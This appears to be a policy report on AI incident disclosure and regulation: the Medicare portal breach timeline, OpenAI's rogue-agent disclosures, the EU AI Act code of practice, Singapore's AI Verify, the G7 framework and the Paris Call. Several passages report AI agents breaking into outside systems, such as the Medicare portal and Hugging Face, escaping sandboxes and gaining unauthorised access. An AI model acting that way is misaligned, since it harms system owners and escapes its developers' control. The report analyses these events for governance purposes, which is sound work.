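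- The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has put such questions to a panel of antitrust experts that includes former senior enforcers. In *The Prompt*, several wanted the new guidelines to bring back safe harbours. When the Chamber asked about AI in November 2026, in *AI & Antitrust*, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The panel's preference seems right for ordinary information sharing. Guidance can protect a useful exchange without protecting an agreement that benefits the companies but harms their customers. But guidance would not stop a private lawsuit, so companies that want to coordinate a slowdown would still need an act of Congress or a favourable court ruling.

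### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

These legal fears concern what companies tell their peers and the government about threats, so they do not explain why a company would be slow to tell a victim about its own agent's actions. The best-documented case is the breach of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

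The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in November, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what, and when:

| Date | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
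| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |
| By 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Each delay had a different cause. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and found it only in a later review of "billions" of test and training runs. Better monitoring would have shortened that period, but a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have.

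The delay over the next 29 days is harder to defend. OpenAI had recorded the incident and could have sent the agency a short warning immediately and the details later. It needed to confirm what had happened, but the flaw remained open in the meantime and an attacker could have found it.

The Australian government then caused a further delay. OpenAI had written to an address for public reports of security problems, which the agency checked once a day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its brief that a duty to report does not give the recipient the capacity to act on reports.

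Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company, saying disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Three other government systems might also have been affected.

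Australia then set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. Its Labor government plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. The breach added to an existing case for that legislation, giving the government "more fuel", according to Information Age. It also gave ministers a domestic example of a foreign company deciding when the government would learn about an intrusion into its own systems.

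### Hugging Face and OpenAI's list of cases

OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and that case became public before the Medicare breach did. It had already prompted a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act to ask in August for language on containing models.

OpenAI went on to publish a series of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. By 16 October there were 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, so the public learned of many of them months later. OpenAI could act faster when it noticed a problem as it happened. On 26 September Fortune reported that the company had disclosed another escape from a sandbox the previous weekend and was pausing training for a second time.

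Both sides of the debate can cite this record. No known law required OpenAI to search its old runs, and a company that wanted to hide its failures could have left them alone. But OpenAI decided which cases to publish, when to publish them and how to describe them. Readers cannot tell whether the 19 published cases are nearly all of them or a small selection, and most other developers have no comparable list.

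By comparison, UK AISI published a first account of its own July incident a week after discovering it. The cases are not identical, because UK AISI was a public body with a reputation to protect and its staff noticed the incident within days. Still, its example weakens the argument that a useful first notice must wait for a complete investigation.

### California's duty and Washington's warning

California's SB 53 already requires some incident reports, but the duty is narrow. The Medicare breach would not have counted as a loss of control because it injured nobody, and there is no sign that it met any of the law's other definitions of a reportable incident.

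Even if the duty had applied, it would have helped only partly. The law's 15-day limit, counted from 12 August, would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. New York's 72-hour limit, which takes effect in 2027, would have required one by 15 August. But both reports would have gone to American state officials. Neither state's incident duty requires the developer to notify the owner of the computer that its agent broke into.

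Nobody outside California's government yet knows what the reporting duty has produced. The law keeps individual reports out of public records, and the office's first annual summary, with companies' names removed, is not due until 2027. An empty summary could mean that no serious incidents occurred, that companies failed to report them, or that the definition was too narrow to cover them.

A separate federal rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Bureaucracy Times reports that the rule missed its legal deadline in October 2025 and has been under White House review since 1 October 2026. The duty to report would fall on the victim of an attack, but a victim such as a hospital may not notice the intrusion. In the Medicare case, only the developer knew about the intrusion.

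In October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", half-hearted repairs or companies that avoid responsibility. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, one of the Force's vice chairs, will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

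The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Its warning therefore has an uncertain legal basis, much like the government's requests in the summer to delay models. A company that reports late would face no published penalty, but it would remember that Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. That precedent may be enough to make companies report quickly, but it does not define late reporting or protect companies that report in good faith.

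Demands for firmer rules have grown alongside these cases. In November, British MPs listed incident reporting among the gaps in their country's approach, and Senator Scott Wiener said it was a mistake to leave such hacks out of SB 53. The incidents probably influenced these demands more than any sharing programme did. But legislators could discuss many of the incidents only because a company had chosen to publish them, so voluntary transparency can lead to demands for regulation.

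### Candour and delay

Opponents of broad reporting duties argue that compulsion makes companies less candid, because engineers who would tell a peer about a near miss may consult a lawyer before telling a regulator. The Forum adds that vague definitions produce inconsistent reports, that too many minor reports can bury a serious one, and that short deadlines produce unreliable accounts if companies must explain the cause before they understand it.

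Much of this is persuasive for jailbreaks and near misses, but there is little direct evidence of how strong the effect would be in AI. The lapses of the 2015 Act offer a rough test. If fear of legal consequences determined what companies share, sharing should have fallen sharply when the Act's protections lapsed, but Daniel saw no such fall. He observed established members of a cybersecurity network during short gaps, so this does not show how an AI developer would respond to a permanent duty to report its own failures.

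The more serious danger is that companies would search less for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking back through old runs. If every discovery could lead to a fine, companies would have a reason not to look, and if the reporting deadline began at discovery, they could avoid having to report by not looking. Legislators can reduce this problem by requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep records, and by punishing late or false reports more heavily than the incidents themselves.

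Supporters of mandatory disclosure have the better argument when an AI agent has harmed or broken into someone else's system. The owner cannot protect the system without knowing about the intrusion, and the developer may benefit from delaying disclosure. In the Medicare case, a large company with a security team and a stated willingness to disclose still took four weeks to report the intrusion by email. A reporting duty that applied only to injury or very large losses would not have covered that intrusion.

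A workable law could therefore require developers to send a brief notice to the owner and a public authority within a few days of discovering any unauthorised access, and a fuller report once they understand the cause. The notice would not have to explain the cause, which answers the Forum's objection to rushed analysis. Developers could still report near misses and jailbreaks through confidential voluntary channels, as happens with many near misses in aviation.

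The Super Intelligence Force could ask for the same notices without a law, and officials could promise not to punish companies that send them. But only legislation can give those companies immunity from lawsuits by subscribers, victims or state attorneys general. By early December, Congress had not extended even the existing protection for cyber threat information beyond the following week.

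## The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union began with a law, whereas American legislators turned existing company promises into law. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets broad duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how companies can meet them. Independent experts wrote the code in 2024 and 2025, with comments from companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must meet the duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Four months later, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

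### Two tiers of duties

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the requirements into two tiers. The first applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Each provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

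The second tier applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

That threshold may already be too low. The experts who drafted the safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test.

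The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Companies have until August 2027 to make older ones comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Separate workshops for model developers

Four working groups began drafting the code in September 2024. Their 13 chairs and vice-chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

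*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) puts the number of participants at over 1,000. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that more than 1,000 applied and that the AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, approved nearly 400 organisations.

These participants had unequal access. The chairs held dedicated workshops for companies that develop models, and nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American. Everyone else attended large online meetings where they could speak only if they had a slot and could not post comments. They submitted questions in advance through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.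 According to one participant, the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained that developers were the ones at a disadvantage, because other participants heavily outnumbered them. But numbers matter less to a company that can question the drafters directly. The workshops were also defensible, since the chairs needed to know whether developers could carry out the tests that the chairs were writing into the code. It is harder to justify withholding the minutes from other participants, which Corporate Europe Observatory's sources say happened despite a promise to share them.

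Access narrowed further near the end of the drafting. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati wrote in June 2025 that the Commission had met bilaterally with a few leading American companies and given them exclusive access to the latest text. The Commission published no draft between March and July, so outsiders cannot trace late changes to those meetings.

### Did companies weaken the text?

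Part of this charge can be checked against Microsoft's written requests. Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in Germany's public register of lobbying, shows that the company sent the German economy ministry comments on the code's second draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, in February 2025 and on the third, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, in April. Most of the requests below come from these two papers, but the one on discrimination comes from lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained.

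| What Microsoft asked for | What the final text does |
|---|---|
| No fixed share of engineering hours for safety work | Sets no such share |
| No routine reports every six months | Requires a yearly review of the company's framework, and six-monthly updates on its most capable models, with exceptions |
| No assessment of each new model soon after the company first notifies the Commission | Has no separate assessment at that stage |
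| No duty to report near misses | Requires near misses only as part of a report on a related serious incident |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination as an optional risk | Leaves it off the list of named risks, but tells companies to consider discrimination when they look for others |
| Outside evaluation as an option | Makes it compulsory, with two exceptions |
| "Harmful manipulation" off the list of named risks | Keeps it on the list |

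The treatment of discrimination is the clearest case of successful lobbying. Google and Microsoft made their request in identical wording, and the third draft moved the risk of discrimination to the optional category. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

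The drafters argued that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the businesses that build products on it should be responsible for human rights violations, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*. The law firm describes the final version as a compromise. Fundamental rights are still not among the named risks, but companies must search for further systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

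The copyright provisions shifted further in the companies' favour. The second draft would have required companies to investigate the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others, while the third called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* noted that the first draft went beyond the Act by requiring external tests, since the Act lets a company choose between internal and external ones. Microsoft made the same legal argument, and it was a good one, but the chairs kept the requirement, so the code still demands more external testing than the Act does on its face. Industry therefore won real concessions on other points but did not control the text.

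The Commission had not answered Corporate Europe Observatory's questions when the group published its investigation. When the code was finished, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen presented industry's involvement as a strength. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs", she said, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs of the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

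Industry groups were fairly pleased with the code. The Business Software Alliance welcomed its better protection for trade secrets and greater flexibility (Agence Europe, *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, found the text simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts, but still wanted vague testing duties revised and bureaucracy greatly reduced.

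### One model's path through the safety chapter

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter explains how to comply with EU copyright law when collecting training data. These two are for all providers, while the much longer safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

Suppose a signatory is preparing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the safety chapter, it would go through these steps:

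1. **Framework.** The company writes down how it will judge risk. For cyberattacks, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and the safeguards each level calls for. It sends the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. **Scenarios.** It works out how the harm might happen. One scenario might have a criminal group using the model to break into hospitals.
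3. **Internal tests.** Its staff try to get the most out of the model, using at least the skills and tools that such a group would have. The code considers 20 business days enough for most evaluations. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. **Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators run their own tests, with access to the version that has the fewest safeguards. The company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.
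5. **Decision.** The company compares the results with its own criteria and adds a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it goes ahead.
6. **Report.** By the day of release, the AI Office must have a Model Report that explains why the risk is acceptable. This includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from the outside evaluators.

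If the model later contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days after learning of the model's involvement to send the AI Office a first report. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

In step 5, a signatory promises to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, much as companies promised in Seoul. California's SB 53 has a similar framework duty but leaves out this commitment. The signatory still decides what "acceptable" means, but it has to justify the decision to a regulator that can ask for more evidence.

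The AI Office does not approve models in advance. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once. The public sees less than the Office does, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The code also defines evaluator independence more precisely than the White House accord. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. But the company selects the evaluator, and the code does not specify whether a large fee creates financial dependence.

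### Who signed and what they gained

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not done so by the end of 2025.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. It had announced this in February 2025, five months before the text was final, which suggests that the politics mattered more to it than the exact wording. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list of signatories.

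A signatory can point to the code when the Commission asks how it complies with the Act. Christoph notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that have not signed the code can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers. They must also show that their own methods satisfy the Act. Signing is therefore convenient, but the Commission can still investigate a signatory that has broken the rules.

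Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. This could be useful because much of the code depends on terms that need interpretation, such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". The taskforce also gives companies a regular opportunity to influence that interpretation.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the European Commission had to rely on cooperation. The AI Office received information from developers and held what it called technical compliance dialogues. The Commission still describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice". It has not published how many reports companies have submitted, and the reports are confidential.

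The limits of this approach showed in spring 2026, when the European Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model. OpenAI had offered access to one of its new models, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic took longer, and a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in June, after months of requests. The approaching start of those powers may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, though it has not said so.

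Since 2 August the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine a company solely for refusing to answer a request or blocking an evaluation.

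The digital omnibus, a package of amendments, did not change these dates. According to the European Commission, it postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. It also made the AI Office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The Commission used its new authority within a month. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the Commission sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says the questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice. The Star's *EU questions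 dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step to a possible investigation.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already talking to both companies before its powers began. The talks followed separate incidents in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

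Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. It then sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). UK AISI could not have sent such requests.

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had announced no investigation by 6 December.

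The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters in October that this could put the incidents outside the Commission's authority. The exemption is sensible, since researchers should not have to involve a regulator in every experiment.

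Bloomberg's sources said the exemption could be avoided by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies failed to assess their risks properly. The Act's wording gives this some support, because Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. It would be odd to require a company to assess the dangers of development and then ignore a danger that development had caused. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a planned trial better than an agent that escapes from a sandbox.

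The Commission's case would be easier to make if a model involved was already on the market when the incident occurred than if it was an internal prototype. The Commission would also have to show that the risk was systemic and affected the EU, which is presumably why it asked whether the incidents had hit any European organisations.

The code cannot settle whether the Act covers internal testing, because a voluntary code cannot extend the law. Signatories promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. If a court found that the Act does not cover internal testing, that part of the promise would be no more enforceable than the Seoul pledges.

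### What a binding duty adds to a voluntary code

Meta declined to sign the code, but it still has to assess the risks of any advanced model it offers in Europe, and the Commission can fine it if it does not. This is the main difference between co-regulation and a pledge like the one in Seoul, where a company that declined to sign had no further obligation.

Under the AI Act, if a company under scrutiny offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This turns voluntary commitments into legal obligations one company at a time, without new legislation.

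Companies kept their bargaining power under co-regulation because the Commission wanted their signatures. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that without them the code would be "a massive waste of resources", so the drafters had to offer enough to get companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission undervalued its own position, since it could have given the code general validity without any signatures, perhaps in a stricter version. They are right about the law, but in early 2025 the Commission was promising to cut regulation, and the US government was pressing it to pause the Act.

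Corporate Europe Observatory traces the industry's influence further back, to the final negotiations on the Act in December 2023. It argues that lobbying weakened the binding duties and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. If so, the promise of a code helped prevent a stricter Act. However, the group is a committed critic of the industry, and negotiators also had a practical reason to leave technical details out of a law that would be hard to amend.

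The Commission's shortage of staff is a more immediate problem. In spring 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. They noted that UK AISI had recruited leading experts through higher pay and faster hiring, even though it had no rules to enforce. With so few people to check long technical reports from several developers, the AI Office will have to rely heavily on outside evaluators the developers choose.

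## Singapore's AI Verify, the G7 reporting framework and the Paris Call

Most governments have no law comparable to the EU's AI Act, and some have focused on voluntary international programmes. Singapore has offered companies a set of testing tools called AI Verify since 2022. Since 2025, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, has invited developers to answer a public questionnaire about how they manage risk. In November 2026, France gathered governments and companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

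### What AI Verify tests

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the country's technology sector, built AI Verify for conventional AI, such as a bank's model for deciding on loans. A company runs the software on its own model and data. The technical tests cover three properties:

- **Fairness.** The software compares error rates between groups. It might show that the bank's model wrongly rejects 12% of creditworthy women and 7% of creditworthy men.
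- **Robustness.** It alters the inputs slightly, for example by blurring a photograph, and measures how much accuracy falls.
- **Explainability.** It estimates which inputs had the most influence on the model's decisions.

The company also answers a checklist on matters software cannot measure, such as who is accountable for the system and when a person can overrule it. It then receives a report that it can use or publish. The report has no pass mark, so the bank has to decide whether a gap of five percentage points is acceptable.

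In 2023 IMDA made the software free for anyone to use and change, and set up the AI Verify Foundation to develop it. The first "premier" members, which help IMDA set the foundation's direction, were Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the Singaporean firm Aicadium. More than 60 other companies joined as general members at the start. Membership does not certify a company's products. The original tools could not test chatbots, so in 2024 the foundation added Moonshot, a second set of tools for testing large language models.

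### Pairing companies with outside testers

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 and published the results that May. The pilot paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations using generative AI in ten industries, according to *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025). More than 100 people took part, across nine countries and territories, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*.

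The pilot tested the products that businesses build on models, while most of the testing described so far, including that of UK AISI and CAISI, is of the models themselves. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons for this difference. A product has to work in a particular setting, and a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office help desk. A product also connects the model to databases and older software, and any of those connections can fail even when the model works well.

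The ground rules therefore required each product to contain at least one large language model or similar model, and to be in use or intended for use. Testers had to examine the whole product, not just the company's paperwork, and had to come from a different organisation from the one that had built or deployed it.

For example, such a test could cover a product that a hospital uses to summarise patients' letters for doctors. Its worst likely error would be to leave out a drug allergy.

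1. The hospital and the testers choose 300 old letters that mention an allergy. Doctors list the allergies in each one.
2. The product summarises the letters. A second language model compares the summaries with the doctors' lists, and doctors check a sample of its verdicts.
3. The product has missed an allergy in six summaries, or 2%.
4. The testers look at each stage of the product and find that in five of the six cases a program for reading scanned pages had dropped a page. The language model never saw the allergy, so a test of the model alone would not have found the fault.
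5. The hospital repairs the product, and the testers repeat the test with 300 new letters. This time it misses nothing.

The second result is good but does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 letters would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore rule out rates much above 1% with reasonable confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a hospital that summarises 10,000 such letters a year would miss about 50 allergies, which is a good reason to have a doctor keep checking the summaries.

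### The pilot's lessons and Singapore's rules

The main lesson was that risks depend heavily on the industry, language and use. TechNode Global reports that participants found it hard to narrow general risks down to specific tests, and that IMDA recommended involving subject experts throughout a product's life. People also had to interpret the results. The foundation's executive director said "the technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust", according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, a page from Singapore's Economic Development Board.

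These lessons went into official guidance. IMDA (2025) said that the pilot's insights "provided the blueprint" for its Testing Starter Kit for generative AI, which it published as a draft for comment. The draft covered invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and prompts designed to defeat safeguards. This is direct evidence of influence, since the agency that wrote the guidance named the pilot as its source. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, the announcement with which the digital ministry (MDDI) launched the pilot, said that the pilot would shape future standards for AI testing and give practical input to governance frameworks.

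The Starter Kit is voluntary, however, and no Singaporean law is known to require companies to use the kit, AI Verify or an outside tester. Singapore does have some binding rules on AI, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections, but that law concerns deceptive content and does not appear to stem from the testing programmes. For AI agents, the government has again chosen guidance and experiments. Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* describes a sandbox in which the government tests agents with Google.

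There is no sign that the pilot forestalled a law either. Ministers are not known to have dropped an AI bill because of it, and Singapore had already preferred voluntary tools for years. But the foundation hoped the pilot would lay the groundwork for accrediting testers, which could matter if a legislature makes outside audits compulsory.

### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7's programme began at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. That October, the leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include testing models before and after release, reporting their capabilities and limits, sharing information on incidents, securing model weights and marking AI-generated content. These actions resemble the pledges AI companies made to the White House that July.

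The code had no way of showing whether anyone followed it. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that does policy research for its members, opened a reporting framework for this purpose. An organisation describes its practices in seven areas:

- how it identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and protects its systems
- what it publishes about its models
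- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
- what safety research it supports
- how its work serves wider human interests

Developers can answer most of the questions by describing their practices. A developer might explain how it uses outside experts to test a model, but it does not have to say how many faults they found or whether it delayed a release. The OECD publishes the answers online, but no independent body audits them.

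Twenty organisations had responded to the G7 reporting framework by September 2025, when the OECD published an analysis of their responses. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. The analysis found that developers combined several methods of evaluating risk, including adversarial testing, and that larger technology companies tended to report more developed practices. Tools for tracing AI-generated content were still at an early stage in many organisations. Because the organisations volunteered and described their own practices, developers with poor practices could stay away, and an organisation that writes well may look safer than it is.

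The questionnaire still has some advantages. It covers internal matters that an outside test can miss, such as who handles an incident at night, and it lets a company give many governments the same public account. If a later event contradicts that account, critics can quote it, and in some countries a false public statement could break consumer law.

### Japan and the limits of the G7 reports

Japan has made the most use of the Hiroshima Process, but it has used the code, not the companies' reports. In April 2024 its government published voluntary AI guidelines for business, which repeat the Hiroshima principles for developers of advanced systems and refer those developers to the code. The shared wording and the stated source both suggest that the Hiroshima Process influenced the guidelines. The reporting framework opened ten months later, so companies' answers cannot have shaped the guidelines.

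The reports also cannot have been the origin of Japan's AI Promotion Act, because the cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025 and the OECD published the first answers in April. The act requires the government to draw up guidelines in keeping with international norms, which could include the Hiroshima code, but it sets no fines for developers.

Japanese officials may have read the reports since then and learned from them. No published rule in Japan or another G7 country is known to cite a company's answers as its basis. Regulators would struggle to use these answers because nobody has checked them, which makes them weak grounds for a legal duty, and because companies describe similar practices in different terms.

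The framework has also lost some of its political support. The G7 updated it in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the Évian summit the following month did not mention the Hiroshima Process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The leaders adopted nine declarations and had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others.

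### What the Paris Call promises

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call meeting on 9 November 2026, with many of the roughly 50 participants joining by video. The declaration cites the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments as groundwork, and it contains promises by governments as well as companies. The main ones, from the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), are these:

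| Who | What they promised | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Who will write it, and by when |
| Everyone | Publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and build a shared public repository | Who decides what is sensitive |
| Everyone | Comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | What happens in a country without such standards |
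| Everyone | Share information on serious cyber incidents and losses of control | Any deadline, and whether a new mechanism is needed |
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limits and known risks | How much detail to give |
| Developers | Support tests by qualified independent evaluators | When such tests are "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Developers | Have mechanisms to shut down models they control, including in training and internal use | When to use them |
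| Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | What legal protection they would provide |

The shutdown promise drew the most attention. The Paris text requires companies to have the means to stop a model but, unlike the Seoul commitments, does not specify when they must hold back. It does explicitly cover internal use, which the Seoul text did not, and this was a sensible addition after the break-ins of 2026.

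Governments were more cautious about liability. They said they "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but did not promise to pass any law.

The list of signatories changed as others joined. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese company Sakana AI was on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explained why.

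The official texts also differ slightly. In the French presidency's copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants agreed that results were urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian copy leaves out verification. The word appears only in a statement of shared priorities, so the difference does not change any commitment.

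*Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Scott, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions but did not sign for his country. Of the six companies behind the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed.

### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

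*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent think tank that works on major risks from AI, said the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had made a similar complaint about the declaration from February's New Delhi AI summit in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). It has also helped to lead an international campaign for "red lines", things no AI system should be allowed to do.

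No signatory is publicly known to have answered CeSIA directly, but Macron's account of the meeting in effect defends the declaration. He wrote that everyone had made commitments on independent public evaluation, alerts after serious incidents and developers' responsibility, and that these would guarantee safety. The French group SaferAI also backed the declaration, as did LawZero, the safety organisation of Yoshua Bengio, who helped to draft the EU code. Their support suggests that some people who want strict rules thought the declaration was worth having.

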